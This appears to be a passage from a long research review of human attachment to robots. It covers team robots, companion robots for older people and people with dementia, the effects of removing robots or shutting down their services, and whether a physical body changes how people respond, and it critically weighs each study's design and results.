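Building the robot's head is a more useful check on whether attachment helps, because it raised attachment without giving the team a common identity. It had no correlation with completion time, but that isn't strong evidence against a benefit. If attachment helped as much as You and Robert estimate, building the head would have had a correlation of only about −0.1 with completion time, which this experiment was too small to detect.

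These robots were also not pure tools, since they had heads and said "Okay" when they picked up a bottle. Participants used them for less than half an hour, which is too short to show lasting attachment.

A bond with a robot can also divide a team. In their 2019 experiment, You and Robert studied 44 teams, again with two people and two robots, to see whether each person would pair off with a robot, as a team of two engineers and two accountants can split by profession. Such subgroups formed when people identified with their own robots, that is, saw them as part of themselves. Identifying with the whole team made subgroups less likely. You and Robert (2023), in *Subgroup formation in human–robot teams*, later combined a laboratory experiment with a qualitative study. The University of Michigan School of Information summarised the danger as a team that starts to work like two competing ones.

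These results are compatible with the 2018 findings if the effect of attachment depends on whether people share the robot. Both experiments gave each person a separate robot, and someone attached to their own may pull away from a colleague who has another. Connor's team shared its robots and voted on their names, so fondness for a robot may have given its members one more thing in common and brought them closer together.

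### What designers can change

Some users may become attached to a robot even if its manufacturer removes its face, voice and friendly gestures. The Roomba and the TALON had none of these features. Both moved, did useful work and needed looking after, and the TALON also took risks in a person's place. A designer can't remove most of these qualities without making the robot worse at its job. Social features may still strengthen attachment, but these studies can't show by how much because none compared a plain robot with a sociable version of the same machine.

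Newer robots may change the kind of attachment as well as its strength. Carpenter's interviewees drove their robots by hand, which probably encouraged them to feel the machine was part of them. A robot that finds its own way might weaken that feeling, but it would also look more like a creature with a will of its own. You and Robert (2018) warn that their results might not hold for autonomous robots.

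In their 2018 paper, You and Robert suggest that employers who worry about too much attachment could move robots from team to team and make them look more like machines, but they tested neither measure. Rotation has a drawback in bomb disposal, where an operator who knows a robot's quirks may work faster and more safely. Manufacturers could reduce this problem by making the controls feel the same on every unit, which would also remove Brady's practical reason for wanting to keep his own robot.

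Rotation could also weaken a team if a shared robot helps hold it together. An employer might do better to assign each robot to a whole team, so that no one person thinks of it as theirs. The study by You and Robert did not cover teams that share a single robot, which they left for future research.

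## Do eldercare robots and robotic pets help people, and is attachment the reason?

Robotic pets and talking companions can make older people less lonely and lift their mood, but the effects in the best-controlled studies are small and often fade. Few trials have measured attachment, and one from 2008 found no link between how attached people were and how much less lonely they became. Such a link would matter to designers, because limiting attachment would take away some of the benefit if people feel better because they have bonded with the machine. If the benefit comes from having something soft to hold or a reason to talk, a robot might help just as much while encouraging less attachment.

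### A robotic seal, switched on and off

PARO is a therapeutic robot seal that moves its flippers, blinks and cries in response to touch and sound. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. It was the largest PARO trial at the time. They randomly assigned whole homes to groups so that residents wouldn't come across another group's seals. Nine homes used PARO, ten used the same seal with its robotic features turned off, and nine continued with usual care.

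A research assistant gave each resident the PARO seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks, leaving the resident with it for 15 minutes each time. In earlier PARO studies a person had guided the sessions, so nobody could tell whether the seal or the guide had helped. The researchers filmed each resident before and during some of the sessions, and coders measured how long the resident looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated.

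The table shows the differences between groups in the main analysis. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Outcome | PARO compared with switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | +13.1* | No seal to look at | No seal to look at |
| Positive talk | +3.6* | Not compared | Not compared |
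| Pleasure | +0.8 | +1.1* | +0.3 |
| Neutral expression | +0.5 | −3.1* | −3.6* |
| Reduction in agitation, from video | +1.3 | +3.3* | +2.1 |
| Agitation score, from staff (lower is better) | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

The working seal held residents' attention better than the switched-off one. The difference was medium for looking (0.61 standard deviations) and small for talking (0.29). The working seal had no clear advantage over the switched-off one for mood or agitation, and it had only small advantages over usual care for pleasure (0.20) and agitation (0.12). The staff ratings showed no effect on agitation, but they are weak evidence because many staff left the forms blank or unfinished.

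Much of the extra pleasure came from novelty. In the first week, PARO's advantage over the switched-off seal was 5.5 points. It fell to 1.6 by week five and 1.2 by week ten, and neither later difference was statistically clear. Residents looked at the working seal more throughout. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the PARO group was no better off than the others on any measure.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy could be an effective substitute for PARO where money is short. PARO costs about $6,000 (Koh, Ang and Casey, 2021, *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*).

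The trial can't show what attachment contributes, because nobody measured it. Residents in the PARO group had little time to form a bond, since they averaged about 26 sessions, or six and a half hours in total. People also grow fond of soft toys, so switching the seal off removed its movement and sound but not necessarily residents' attachment to it.

People can spend more time with a robotic seal if they have it at home. *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) reports a New Zealand trial with 30 people with dementia and their carers. Half of the pairs had PARO, the robotic seal, at home for six weeks, as well as group sessions at a day-care centre. At the centre, the PARO group smiled more and talked more to staff than the control group. The trial found no difference in dementia symptoms, blood pressure or cortisol, but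 it was designed to detect only very large effects.

Some carers still found the seal useful. One gave it to her relative in the morning while getting ready for work, and said the relative was then not distressed at being left alone. The seal seems to have acted as a safe haven, although a carer's report can't show whether another soft object would have worked as well.

Results for other robots are similarly mixed. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues pooled 13 studies of companion robots in dementia care. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* reports that the meta-analysis found a significant change in agitation but not in depression or quality of life.

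### Can a robot make people less lonely?

*Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared the robot dog AIBO with a living dog. *Robotic Dog A Hit With Lonely Seniors* (Hitti, 2008) reports that the trial involved 38 residents of three nursing homes in St Louis. One group had weekly half-hour visits from AIBO for eight weeks, another had visits from a real dog, and a control group had neither. AIBO stayed in its charging cradle during the visits. Some residents and staff were reluctant to interact with it at first, but most got used to it.

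Residents visited by a dog or by the robot AIBO became less lonely than the control group, by similar amounts. In *Robot and dogs equally cut loneliness in elderly*, Abbott (2008) quotes an objection from Sara Kiesler, a researcher in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, who pointed out that a person had brought the robot into the room. She suggested comparing AIBO with a visitor who brought a stuffed animal or a candy bar. The newspaper Dawn reported that the investigator who delivered the dogs did not interact with the residents. That weakens Kiesler's objection but doesn't remove it, because even a silent weekly visitor is a change for a lonely person, and the control group had no visitor.

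Humans played a much larger part in a Japanese trial. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone either to four weeks with a small talking robot called BOCCO emo or to no robot. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and nearly all were women. When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the message to a human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. Relatives could also send messages through it.

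Loneliness scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Murayama and Takase had planned the trial on the assumption that a meaningful difference would be 7 points, the size of the effect in an earlier PARO trial. Well-being also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale, but depression did not clearly change. Participants had about as much contact with friends and family as before, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a change of several contacts a month in either direction.

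The security company SECOM, which helped run the robot service, paid for the trial. Its staff also installed the robots and handed out the questionnaires. Participants knew whether they had a robot, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

Murayama and Takase expect similar results from fully automated robots because people in other studies have described similar experiences with them. But they report that participants found the conversations more authentic because humans wrote the replies. A robot running on a language model may now write equally sympathetic replies at any hour, but this trial can't show how much of the benefit would remain without a person writing them.

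Other trials have had mixed results. Murayama and Takase cite one in which the humanoid robot Pepper did not significantly reduce loneliness in care homes. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those given an AI care robot improved more than a control group on loneliness, isolation and depression. Much cheaper robots may help too. Koh and colleagues reviewed nine studies of the Joy for All robotic cat and dog, which cost between $110 and $130. In the largest, 216 older people received a pet and were less lonely one and two months later. That study had no control group, and many people dropped out, so the people who stayed may have been those who liked the pet.

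The robot dinosaur Pleo was less successful. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (2026), Baisch and Kolling gave it to 29 older people living at home or in nursing homes. Most used it slightly less as the days passed. By the end, participants, especially those with little social support, scored lower on some measures of acceptance. Baisch and Kolling suggest that talking to a machine may make lonely people more aware of their loneliness, but they didn't test this. Lonely people may instead have hoped for more from Pleo. The study compared acceptance at the start and end of the two weeks, so it doesn't show that heavier users accepted Pleo less.

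A much longer study raises further doubts about lasting effects. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), five Japanese women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone used RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp. Each had either mild cognitive impairment or psychosis that began late in life. Several were less lonely after four months, but the improvement didn't last. The psychological scales showed no consistent benefit over the 18 months, yet four of the five women wanted to keep the robot.

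Those four may have valued something the scales don't measure, such as a morning greeting and the weather forecast. One said hearing the date and weather "creates my rhythm". The fifth gave up the robot because its conversation was repetitive. A robot running on a language model might have kept her interest longer, but nobody tested one in this study.

### ElliQ and Hyodol

The most impressive figures for ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot for older people, come from its maker and its customers. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which was co-written by staff of the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, reports a survey of 173 users. Of these, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Another 105 users did not respond, and those who did had used the robot on more days. The company also had ElliQ ask the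 survey questions itself, which may have encouraged polite answers.

New York State's Office for the Aging, which supplied the robots to residents, reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" among 107 users. This probably means that 95% of them said they felt less lonely, since a 95% drop in loneliness itself is hard to believe. Some of these people were also in the other survey, so the two results are not independent. Neither survey had a control group, and Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials.

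Independent commentary on ElliQ is mostly about how it interacts with users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that the robot surprised or annoyed some users by starting conversations, and that people in other studies found such behaviour rude, intrusive or patronising.

Hyodol is a South Korean doll robot that plays the part of a grandchild. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), university and hospital researchers Jung, Kim and colleagues followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. Average depression scores fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 15, and the number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell by 2.7 points on the 20-to-80 scale, close to the effect in the BOCCO emo trial.

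These people might have improved without the robot. They also received home care and video interviews that included counselling. The first survey took place in winter and the second in summer and autumn, when mood might be better anyway. Among the 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, depression and loneliness did not change significantly, but a study could easily miss a real effect in a group that small.

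Other results for Hyodol are weaker. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* cites an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which depression improved at three months but not at six. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another study in which loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups of users, but not by a statistically significant amount. On current evidence, Hyodol may well help some people with mild symptoms, but a controlled trial is needed to find out how much.

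### Harms during use

Robotic pets can upset people with dementia who think the pets are alive. In the studies that Koh and colleagues reviewed, some residents turned down a robotic cat because they didn't want the responsibility of looking after it. One man asked for a cage and collar and became frustrated because he thought he had to care for the animal. Another person worried that the cat was unwell when it meowed, and some people became distressed when it rolled over because they thought it was falling.

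In one study, residents who shared robotic pets also became jealous when others used them. The PARO trial by Moyle and colleagues recorded more anger in the PARO group than in usual care in the first and fifth weeks. The trial's videos suggested that a few residents accounted for much of this anger. They were angry because the seal had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because an assistant took it away.

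Koh and colleagues rated most of the studies in their review as poor to fair in quality. The reports of harm come largely from staff notes and interviews, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Talking robots can cause different problems. One woman in the RoBoHoN study sometimes felt that the robot was watching her. Another, who had delusions about an imaginary animal persecuting her, sometimes blamed the animal when the robot stopped speaking. Both women still wanted to keep the robot.

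Limiting attachment would prevent only some of these harms. Jealousy probably requires some fondness for the pet, but giving each resident their own might be a simpler fix. The man who wanted a collar was mistaken about the cat, and he might have worried just as much about a cat he disliked. Staff could help by introducing the pet as a robot, as Koh and colleagues recommend, though residents with poor memory may need reminding. Manufacturers could also let carers turn off the meowing or the rolling.

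### Do people feel better because they bond?

In the AIBO trial, which offers the most direct evidence, Banks and colleagues measured attachment with a modified questionnaire for pet owners. Residents scored high on attachment to both the robot and the living dog. They rated AIBO lower than the living dog on questions about animal rights and welfare, but not on general attachment or on whether it could substitute for people. Attachment scores did not correlate with changes in loneliness, and Banks and colleagues concluded that attachment was not how the visits had helped.

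That conclusion is too strong for such a small trial. If the three groups were about equal in size, only some 25 residents had visits from either dog. In a sample of 25, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate link. If nearly everyone scored high on attachment, the scores also varied little, which would make a link with changes in loneliness harder to detect. And after eight half-hour visits, a high score may have meant only that residents liked the dog.

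The visits also ran on a schedule, so residents saw AIBO just as often whether or not they were attached to it. People who have a robot at home can stop using it, and attachment might help them mainly by keeping them interested enough to continue. A trial with scheduled visits would miss that effect.

Researchers who want to know how a treatment works often use mediation analysis, which divides its effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Suppose they randomly give people either a warm or a plain version of the same robot. In the simplest case:

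total effect on loneliness = (a × b) + c

*a* is how much the warm version raises attachment, *b* is how much loneliness changes with each extra point of attachment among people with the same version, and *c* is the warm version's effect on loneliness that doesn't come through attachment. Suppose that, compared with the plain version, the warm version lowers loneliness by 3 points and raises attachment by 2. If each point of attachment goes with a half-point fall in loneliness, attachment would account for 1 of the 3 points and other routes for the remaining 2.

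Random assignment makes the estimates of *a* and the total effect trustworthy, but not the estimate of *b*, because researchers didn't assign people their level of attachment. Sociable people might bond easily with a robot and also make friends in the care home, which would make attachment look more helpful than it is. The loneliest people might bond most strongly but be the hardest to help, which could hide a real benefit. If researchers measure attachment only at the end, they also can't rule out that people are fond of the robot because they already feel better, just as teams in the LEGO-robot experiment may have grown fonder of their robots after seeing a good finishing time.

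A positive mediation result would therefore be evidence that bonding helps, but not proof. A null result like the AIBO trial's makes a very strong link less likely, but it can't rule out that attachment contributes something.

The RoBoHoN cases suggest that affection for a robot and improvement don't always go together. One woman said she could "forget about the bad things while talking to the robot", and put something cool beside it after it commented on the heat. She was plainly fond of it, but her loneliness and depression scores changed little. The woman who eventually gave up her robot became less lonely, and her score fell from 34 to 26, but she had also started going to day care more often and having more family visits, which may well explain the change. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why fond remarks about a robot are poor evidence of a psychological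 benefit.

Hyodol's activity logs give some support to the opposite view. Jung and colleagues found that depression scores fell by 4.7 points among the 21 people who most often started a free chat with the robot, and by 1.0 point among the 22 who did so least often. How often people stroked or tapped the robot made no clear difference. But chatting is not the same as attachment, and people may chat more because their mood is improving. Those who chatted most may also have started with worse symptoms and had more room to improve. Jung and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

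A newer version of Hyodol uses a language model for conversation. In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) analysed eight months of conversations between this version and 12 people: four older adults, four middle-aged men and four adults with disabilities. In all three groups, people came to treat the robot less as a device and more as a companion. But the researchers deliberately chose regular users, so the study can't show how many users would bond with the robot or whether those who did were better off than those who didn't.

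A better test would randomly assign people to robots that differ only in an attachment-limiting behaviour, and measure both attachment and loneliness. If the limit reduced attachment but loneliness improved as much in both groups, it would have done little harm on that measure. If the limit reduced both attachment and the improvement in loneliness, designers would have reason to reject that particular limit, even if they couldn't tell whether the lost attachment was the cause. The limit might, for instance, have made the robot duller, so that people stopped talking to it.

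How much users lose from a limit meant to prevent attachment will therefore depend on what it removes. A robot that never claims to love its user can still say good morning and ask about her sleep. Cutting conversations short, however, might take away the activity associated with the largest improvements among Hyodol users.

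## What happens when the robot is taken away or stops working?

In the few studies of removal, most people missed the robot for some days and then got used to life without it. A few were still distressed weeks later. Companies have also shut down robots at short notice, but the evidence about those shutdowns comes mainly from press reports and owners' accounts. People often cite this grief as a reason to discourage attachment, since someone who never bonds with a robot won't mourn it.

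### Thirteen older people in Japan

For *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), Yamazaki and colleagues lent the small talking robot RoBoHoN to 13 people aged 71 to 89 near Osaka. Eleven were women, many had some cognitive decline, and all lived alone, one of them in a private room at a nursing home. They kept the robot for 32 to 134 days. The robot sat on a stand, moved its head and arms, wished them good morning and good night, and could chat briefly about the weather or the news. It did not always respond, and people had to speak to it in short sentences.

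The researchers questioned everyone when they removed the robot and again two months later. They also questioned relatives or care staff. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies very much).

| Statement | At removal | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel close to RoBoHoN" | 4.69 | 4.62 |
| "I feel lonely" | 1.77 | 2.77 |
| "I am satisfied with my relationship with RoBoHoN" | 3.69 | 3.54 |
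| Relatives and staff: the person feels lonely | 2.53 | 2.80 |

Only the rise in self-rated loneliness was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The researchers tested seven statements, and a strict correction for multiple tests would put this result just outside the usual threshold. Relatives and staff saw little change.

In the interviews, nine people said they had felt lonely without the robot for between a day and a week. One said she hadn't felt lonely at all, though her daughter thought she had on the first day. Another was lonely for a month, another for one to two months, and the last was still lonely when the researchers came back. Those who recovered quickly often said they had been occupied with other things, such as housework, day care or, for one woman, trouble with her eyes.

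Most people adjusted within a week, but the group felt lonelier two months later. Both can be true because the interview question was about missing the robot, while the rating was about loneliness in general. People may have stopped missing RoBoHoN and still had less company in the evenings. Something unrelated may also have made them lonelier, which can't be ruled out without a control group.

None of the 13 regretted having had the robot. The researchers had asked whether they felt fortunate to have kept company with it, a question that can prompt people to say yes out of politeness, especially when the people asking had lent them the robot. Some answers were more specific. One woman said she used to be shy and dislike talking, and that she had remained more open with others since the robot was taken away.

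A more serious problem is that the researchers did not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived. The loan may have done harm, if removing the robot left people lonelier than they had been at the start. Or it may have given them a temporary benefit, if the robot made them less lonely for a few months and they then returned to normal.

The study also left out some of the people who might have found removal hardest. It began with 18 participants, but two withdrew and three bought a RoBoHoN of their own when the researchers came to collect the loaned one. The researchers excluded those three, who may well have been among the most attached, because they never had to live without the robot.

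### Removal in care homes and family homes

Reactions also varied in Canadian care homes. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that placed 20 Double telepresence robots in five homes in British Columbia between 2021 and 2024. Relatives can steer a Double around a resident's room during a video call. After the robot was gone, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left," and added, "I liked seeing people through him." Another had also enjoyed the video visits but expected to manage well without them because he was used to the telephone next to his bed.

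The first resident may have been grieving for the visits as much as for the machine. If so, the care home could have eased the loss by arranging another way to call. The paper doesn't report how many of the 18 residents in the study felt either way. It also covers an American project with a delivery robot, but the 33 participants there only saw a demonstration, so none of them had a robot that could be taken away.

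*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of taking a robot away, with 40 autistic children aged five to nine. Their families already had Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot, and the children had used it for no more than three months. Half of the children kept the robot, and the parents of the other half put it out of sight for eight weeks.

Parents did not report lasting distress. One said the child asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. On a questionnaire that parents filled in, average anxiety fell from 37.8 to 32.6 among children who kept the robot and stayed at about 40 among those who lost it. Losing the robot therefore did not make children more anxious on average, but they did not improve as the others did.

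The children without the robot did better socially. Their social motivation, also rated by parents, rose from 32.8 to 41.2, while that of the children who kept the robot fell from 35.1 to 30.2. The children without the robot also improved at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, a test that did not depend on parents' opinions. But 11 of the 18 parents interviewed in the removal group said they had started doing more with their child, such as reading together or playing outdoors. The children may have benefited more from that extra attention than from the robot's absence.

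The robot was also removed under favourable conditions. The researchers had warned parents that a child might ask for it and advised them how to respond, and families could have it back after the trial. The reassuring reports cover only 18 of the 20 children who lost the robot, because the other two had no usable results at the end.

### When the company ends the service

Sony launched its first AIBO robotic dog in 1999 and later discontinued it. Zhao and McEwen (2025) recall in *The robot that stayed* that some owners held funerals for their dogs when the company ended support. Others paid an outside firm to keep theirs running. A funeral shows that the owners cared about the dogs, but it is a normal way to mark a loss, so it is poor evidence that the loss harmed them.

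Sony released a new Aibo in 2018. In June 2026 it announced that it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out, but this time it will continue to provide parts and repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Japanese owners can therefore keep the dogs they have.

Jibo was a tabletop robot that wriggled as it chatted and played music. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* reports that the robots said goodbye to their owners in March 2019, 18 months after launch. The company that then held the rights had not said when it would shut the robots down. A child called Maddy wrote to her robot, "I will always love you. Thank you for being my friend."

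Seven months later, a discussion of Jibo on the forum MetaFilter took its title, *I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together* (2019), from the robot's farewell. The opening post described Jibo as "dying", so some owners spent months with a robot that had said goodbye but had not yet stopped working. Zhao and McEwen mention that communities formed around defunct robots such as Jibo and wrote their own software or held farewell events. Jibo also seems to have been revived, because the preface to a repost of DeGeurin's *‘I love you… goodbye’* (2024) quotes a later blog post saying that "Jibo is dead (again)".

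Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten that used a language model running in the cloud. DeGeurin explained in Popular Science that the robot's main functions would end once its maker, Embodied, stopped paying for that service. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that their robots would probably stop working within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024). The company said a crucial funding round had fallen through. It offered no refunds, except possibly to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, and Fudzilla (2024) reported that even those refunds depended on somebody buying the company.

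Embodied also gave parents a guide to breaking the news to their children. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* complained that the robot would not even have a limited standby mode, and said that to a child this would feel like a death in the family.

Embodied then announced, in a letter to owners titled *OpenMoxie Release*, software that would let people run the robot at home without the company's servers. Owners had to install a final update before those servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Embodied Shutdown Bricks Moxie AI Robots, Families Suffer* (2024), calls the robots "completely nonfunctional", but it dates from the week Embodied first announced the shutdown. Families could still lose their Moxie if they missed the letter or found the instructions too technical.

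None of these accounts measured how upset the children were or for how long. They show that some families took the news badly, but not how many.

### A robot that families kept

Luka, the reading robot, lost its purpose more gradually. Zhao and McEwen first studied it in 2021 with 20 families around Toronto whose children were three to six. In spring 2025 they interviewed 19 of those families again. By then the children were seven to ten and no longer needed help with picture books, but 18 families still had the robot.

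Most families used the Luka robot much less after the first year. Ten still had it tell stories now and then, and many kept it charged and on display. Software updates had ended, but Luka's basic functions did not depend on a server, so no company decision forced the families to part with it.

Some children would probably have been upset if they had been forced to stop using the robot. When one family let the robot's battery run flat, nine-year-old Ethan cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He was relieved when they plugged it in and it started again. His mother said they made sure to keep it charged after that.

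The one family that gave Luka away was moving to a smaller home. The daughter had largely stopped using the robot by age seven and agreed to pass it on to a younger cousin. Her mother thought she had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. The handover went smoothly, but it is weak evidence of how a child like Ethan would cope with giving Luka away.

Keeping a robot for four years is also weak evidence of attachment. According to the paper, the families had bought their robots rather than received them from the researchers, and people keep many things they have paid for. The interviews relied on memory, and the reporting is unclear in places. For example, the paper gives the same number to the family that gave Luka away and to one that displayed it under a handmade name plaque.

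Sweatman reports that Clara Xie, a PhD student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot and the personal data stored on it after the owner dies.

### Do people cope better with a prepared ending?

Advice and advance notice might make losing a robot easier, but the evidence so far doesn't settle much. In the trial with autistic children, parents had advice and most reports were calm, whereas Moxie's owners at first expected to have only days before their robots stopped working, and the press described heartbreak. But the cases differ in many other ways. The Japanese participants had their robots for less than five months, while some families could have had a Moxie for four years. Moxie's owners had also lost several hundred dollars. And journalists tend to look for the most upset families, while a trial also counts people who hardly noticed.

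More notice isn't necessarily kinder, either. Jibo's owners had months of warning but no shutdown date, which may have drawn out their sadness. Notice is probably most useful when it gives people time to act, for example by installing software that keeps the robot working or finding it a new home.

Zhao and McEwen suggest that a robot could help by cheerfully proposing that its family donate it to a school or library. They haven't tested the idea, and it could easily backfire with a child who wants to keep the robot and hears it asking to leave. To test whether preparation helps, researchers could recruit people whose robot loans are already due to end and randomly assign half of them to a planned farewell, with some other regular contact to replace the robot. They could then compare the two groups' loneliness and sleep over the following weeks.

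Luka outlasted its software support because it could work offline, and Moxie needed new software to do the same. Users may become more attached to robots that run on language models, which may hold better conversations than RoBoHoN, but many of these robots will depend on a remote server as Moxie did. Their makers could reduce the risk of a sudden loss by building in an offline mode from the start, even if it offered only simple conversation. This would protect users without making them less attached, although a robot that forgot its owner's stories when it went offline might still feel like a different companion.

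### When is sadness a sign of harm?

Khan and Blagrove count separation distress among the signs of any bond, so being upset when a robot is taken away or stops working does not prove that the bond was unhealthy. People also grieve for pets and friends, and no one concludes that they should not have become attached.

Meng and colleagues gave parents a more useful test, asking them to watch for sustained sleep disruption, prolonged difficulty regulating emotions, or a significant decline in everyday functioning. Families could pause the trial if the child's distress persisted. These signs concern how long the distress lasts and how it affects the rest of a person's life, and carers could look for much the same things in adults.

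One woman in the Japanese study said that she still thought of RoBoHoN about seven times a day. She had been lonely for over a month, and a neighbour had lent her a talking, animal-shaped thermometer to keep her company. But she went to day care, where she also met a robotic dog, and her distress gradually eased. Her reaction looks like ordinary sadness, though it lasted longer than most.

The other was the woman in the nursing home, who was 83 and had no relatives. Her case looks much more like harm. A carer said she had been screaming and yelling more often since the robot left, especially at night, and still hadn't got used to its absence after two months.

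Even so, the robot's overall effect on her is unclear. She had screamed every day before it came, and staff realised only after it left that talking to it had calmed her. She may then have returned to her old level of distress and lost a benefit, or become worse than before, in which case she might have been better off without the loan. We can't tell which from the carer's account, and nobody had counted her outbursts before the robot came. She had also become more aggressive towards some residents while she had it.

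The carer thought that staff should not bring the robot back if they would only have to take it away again. Yamazaki and colleagues consider other options for people at such risk, including leaving the robot with them or returning it if they still want it after a week. Limiting the user's attachment might have made the removal easier, but it might also have made the robot less effective at calming her.

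Yamazaki and colleagues also recommend assessing users before taking a robot away, which is sensible but may be difficult in practice. Even having no family may not reliably predict who will struggle. The only other participant without relatives, an 85-year-old woman, said she had felt lonely for just three days.

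## Does a physical body change the attachment?

A physical body changes how people respond to a machine in the short term, but no experiment has shown that it makes them more attached. In experiments, most of them brief, people usually respond better to a robot in the room than to the same character on a screen, and they are more willing to follow its requests. Some people have also formed strong ties with companion chatbots, which have no body.

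Designers who want to limit attachment need to know which features of a robot produce it. If touch matters most, a hard plastic shell might reduce attachment more than any change to what the robot says, but the shell would make little difference if people bond through conversation.

### A body, a shared room and touch

Most home robots have a body, share a room with their users and are within reach. Researchers can study these three features separately by varying what people interact with.

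| What the user meets | Physical body | In the same room | User can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text or voice chatbot | No | No | No |
| An animated character on a screen | No | No | No |
| A robot on live video | Yes | No | No |
| A virtual character seen through mixed-reality glasses | No | Appears to be | No |
| A robot behind a barrier | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robotic seal on the user's lap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

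*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of sharing a room with a robot. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either physically present or on live video. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it either way. But when the robot was in the room, they left it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an odd request, which was to throw books into the trash, according to *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019). The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer.

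Everyone in that experiment met the same robot, so the result is about the effect of the robot's presence, not of its having a body. It is also weak evidence about attachment, because people may obey a security guard and keep their distance from him without being fond of him.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found a similar pattern. Robots were more persuasive and were viewed more positively in the room than on a screen. People responded in much the same way to robots and virtual characters when both were on a screen. Li concluded that physical presence matters more than having a body. The survey compared the direction of the results, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

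Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017. In 63.1% of them the results wholly favoured a physical robot over a virtual or bodiless alternative, and in 6.1% they were wholly or mostly unfavourable to it. The rest leaned towards the robot or showed no difference. These percentages don't show how large the effects were, and journals may have been less willing to publish studies that found no effect.

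Most of the studies were short and took place in laboratories. Deng and colleagues argue that first impressions of a robot's body matter less in longer interactions, because people learn what the robot can really do from how it behaves. They describe a 2012 study by Segura and colleagues in which people chose a physical companion more often than its virtual version, but their ratings of the two did not reflect that preference. Researchers who rely only on questionnaires could miss such a preference.

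A physical body may not make a robot feel more like a social partner if people can't touch it. Khan and Blagrove cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which a physical body increased social presence, the sense of being with a social partner, when people could touch the robot. When the researchers restricted touch, the body had no effect or a negative one. People may have been disappointed that they couldn't stroke a robot that looked meant to be stroked, so a robot without that look might not have the same problem.

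### The same language model with and without a body

Recent experiments have used the same language model in a robot and a chatbot, which makes the conversations more alike. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 university students to do daily therapy exercises at home for two weeks. Fourteen used a Blossom robot with a grey crocheted cover, and twelve used a chatbot. GPT-3.5 led the exercises in both groups. The robot moved its head from side to side as it spoke, and up and down as if breathing while it waited.

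Students with the robot opened up more over time. The average share of their replies that revealed strong opinions, judgements or emotions rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last. In the chatbot group, it fell from 20% to 12%. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (p = 0.01), with an effect size of 0.09, where 1 would mean it explained all the variation. Active engagement also rose with the robot (from 84% to 90%) and fell with the chatbot (from 79% to 69%), though that effect was smaller (0.03).

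This result challenges Deng and colleagues' suggestion that a machine without a body should be good enough when people have to reveal personal information. But it is weak evidence about bodies, because the robot also read the model's messages aloud, and hearing a voice may have encouraged students to confide. With so few students, a handful of unusually talkative ones could have changed the averages. The exercises also became optional after the eighth day, so the last day's results may partly reflect which students were still keen.

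Disclosure is also different from attachment. A student might tell the robot a great deal because the exercise requires it, then return it without regret.

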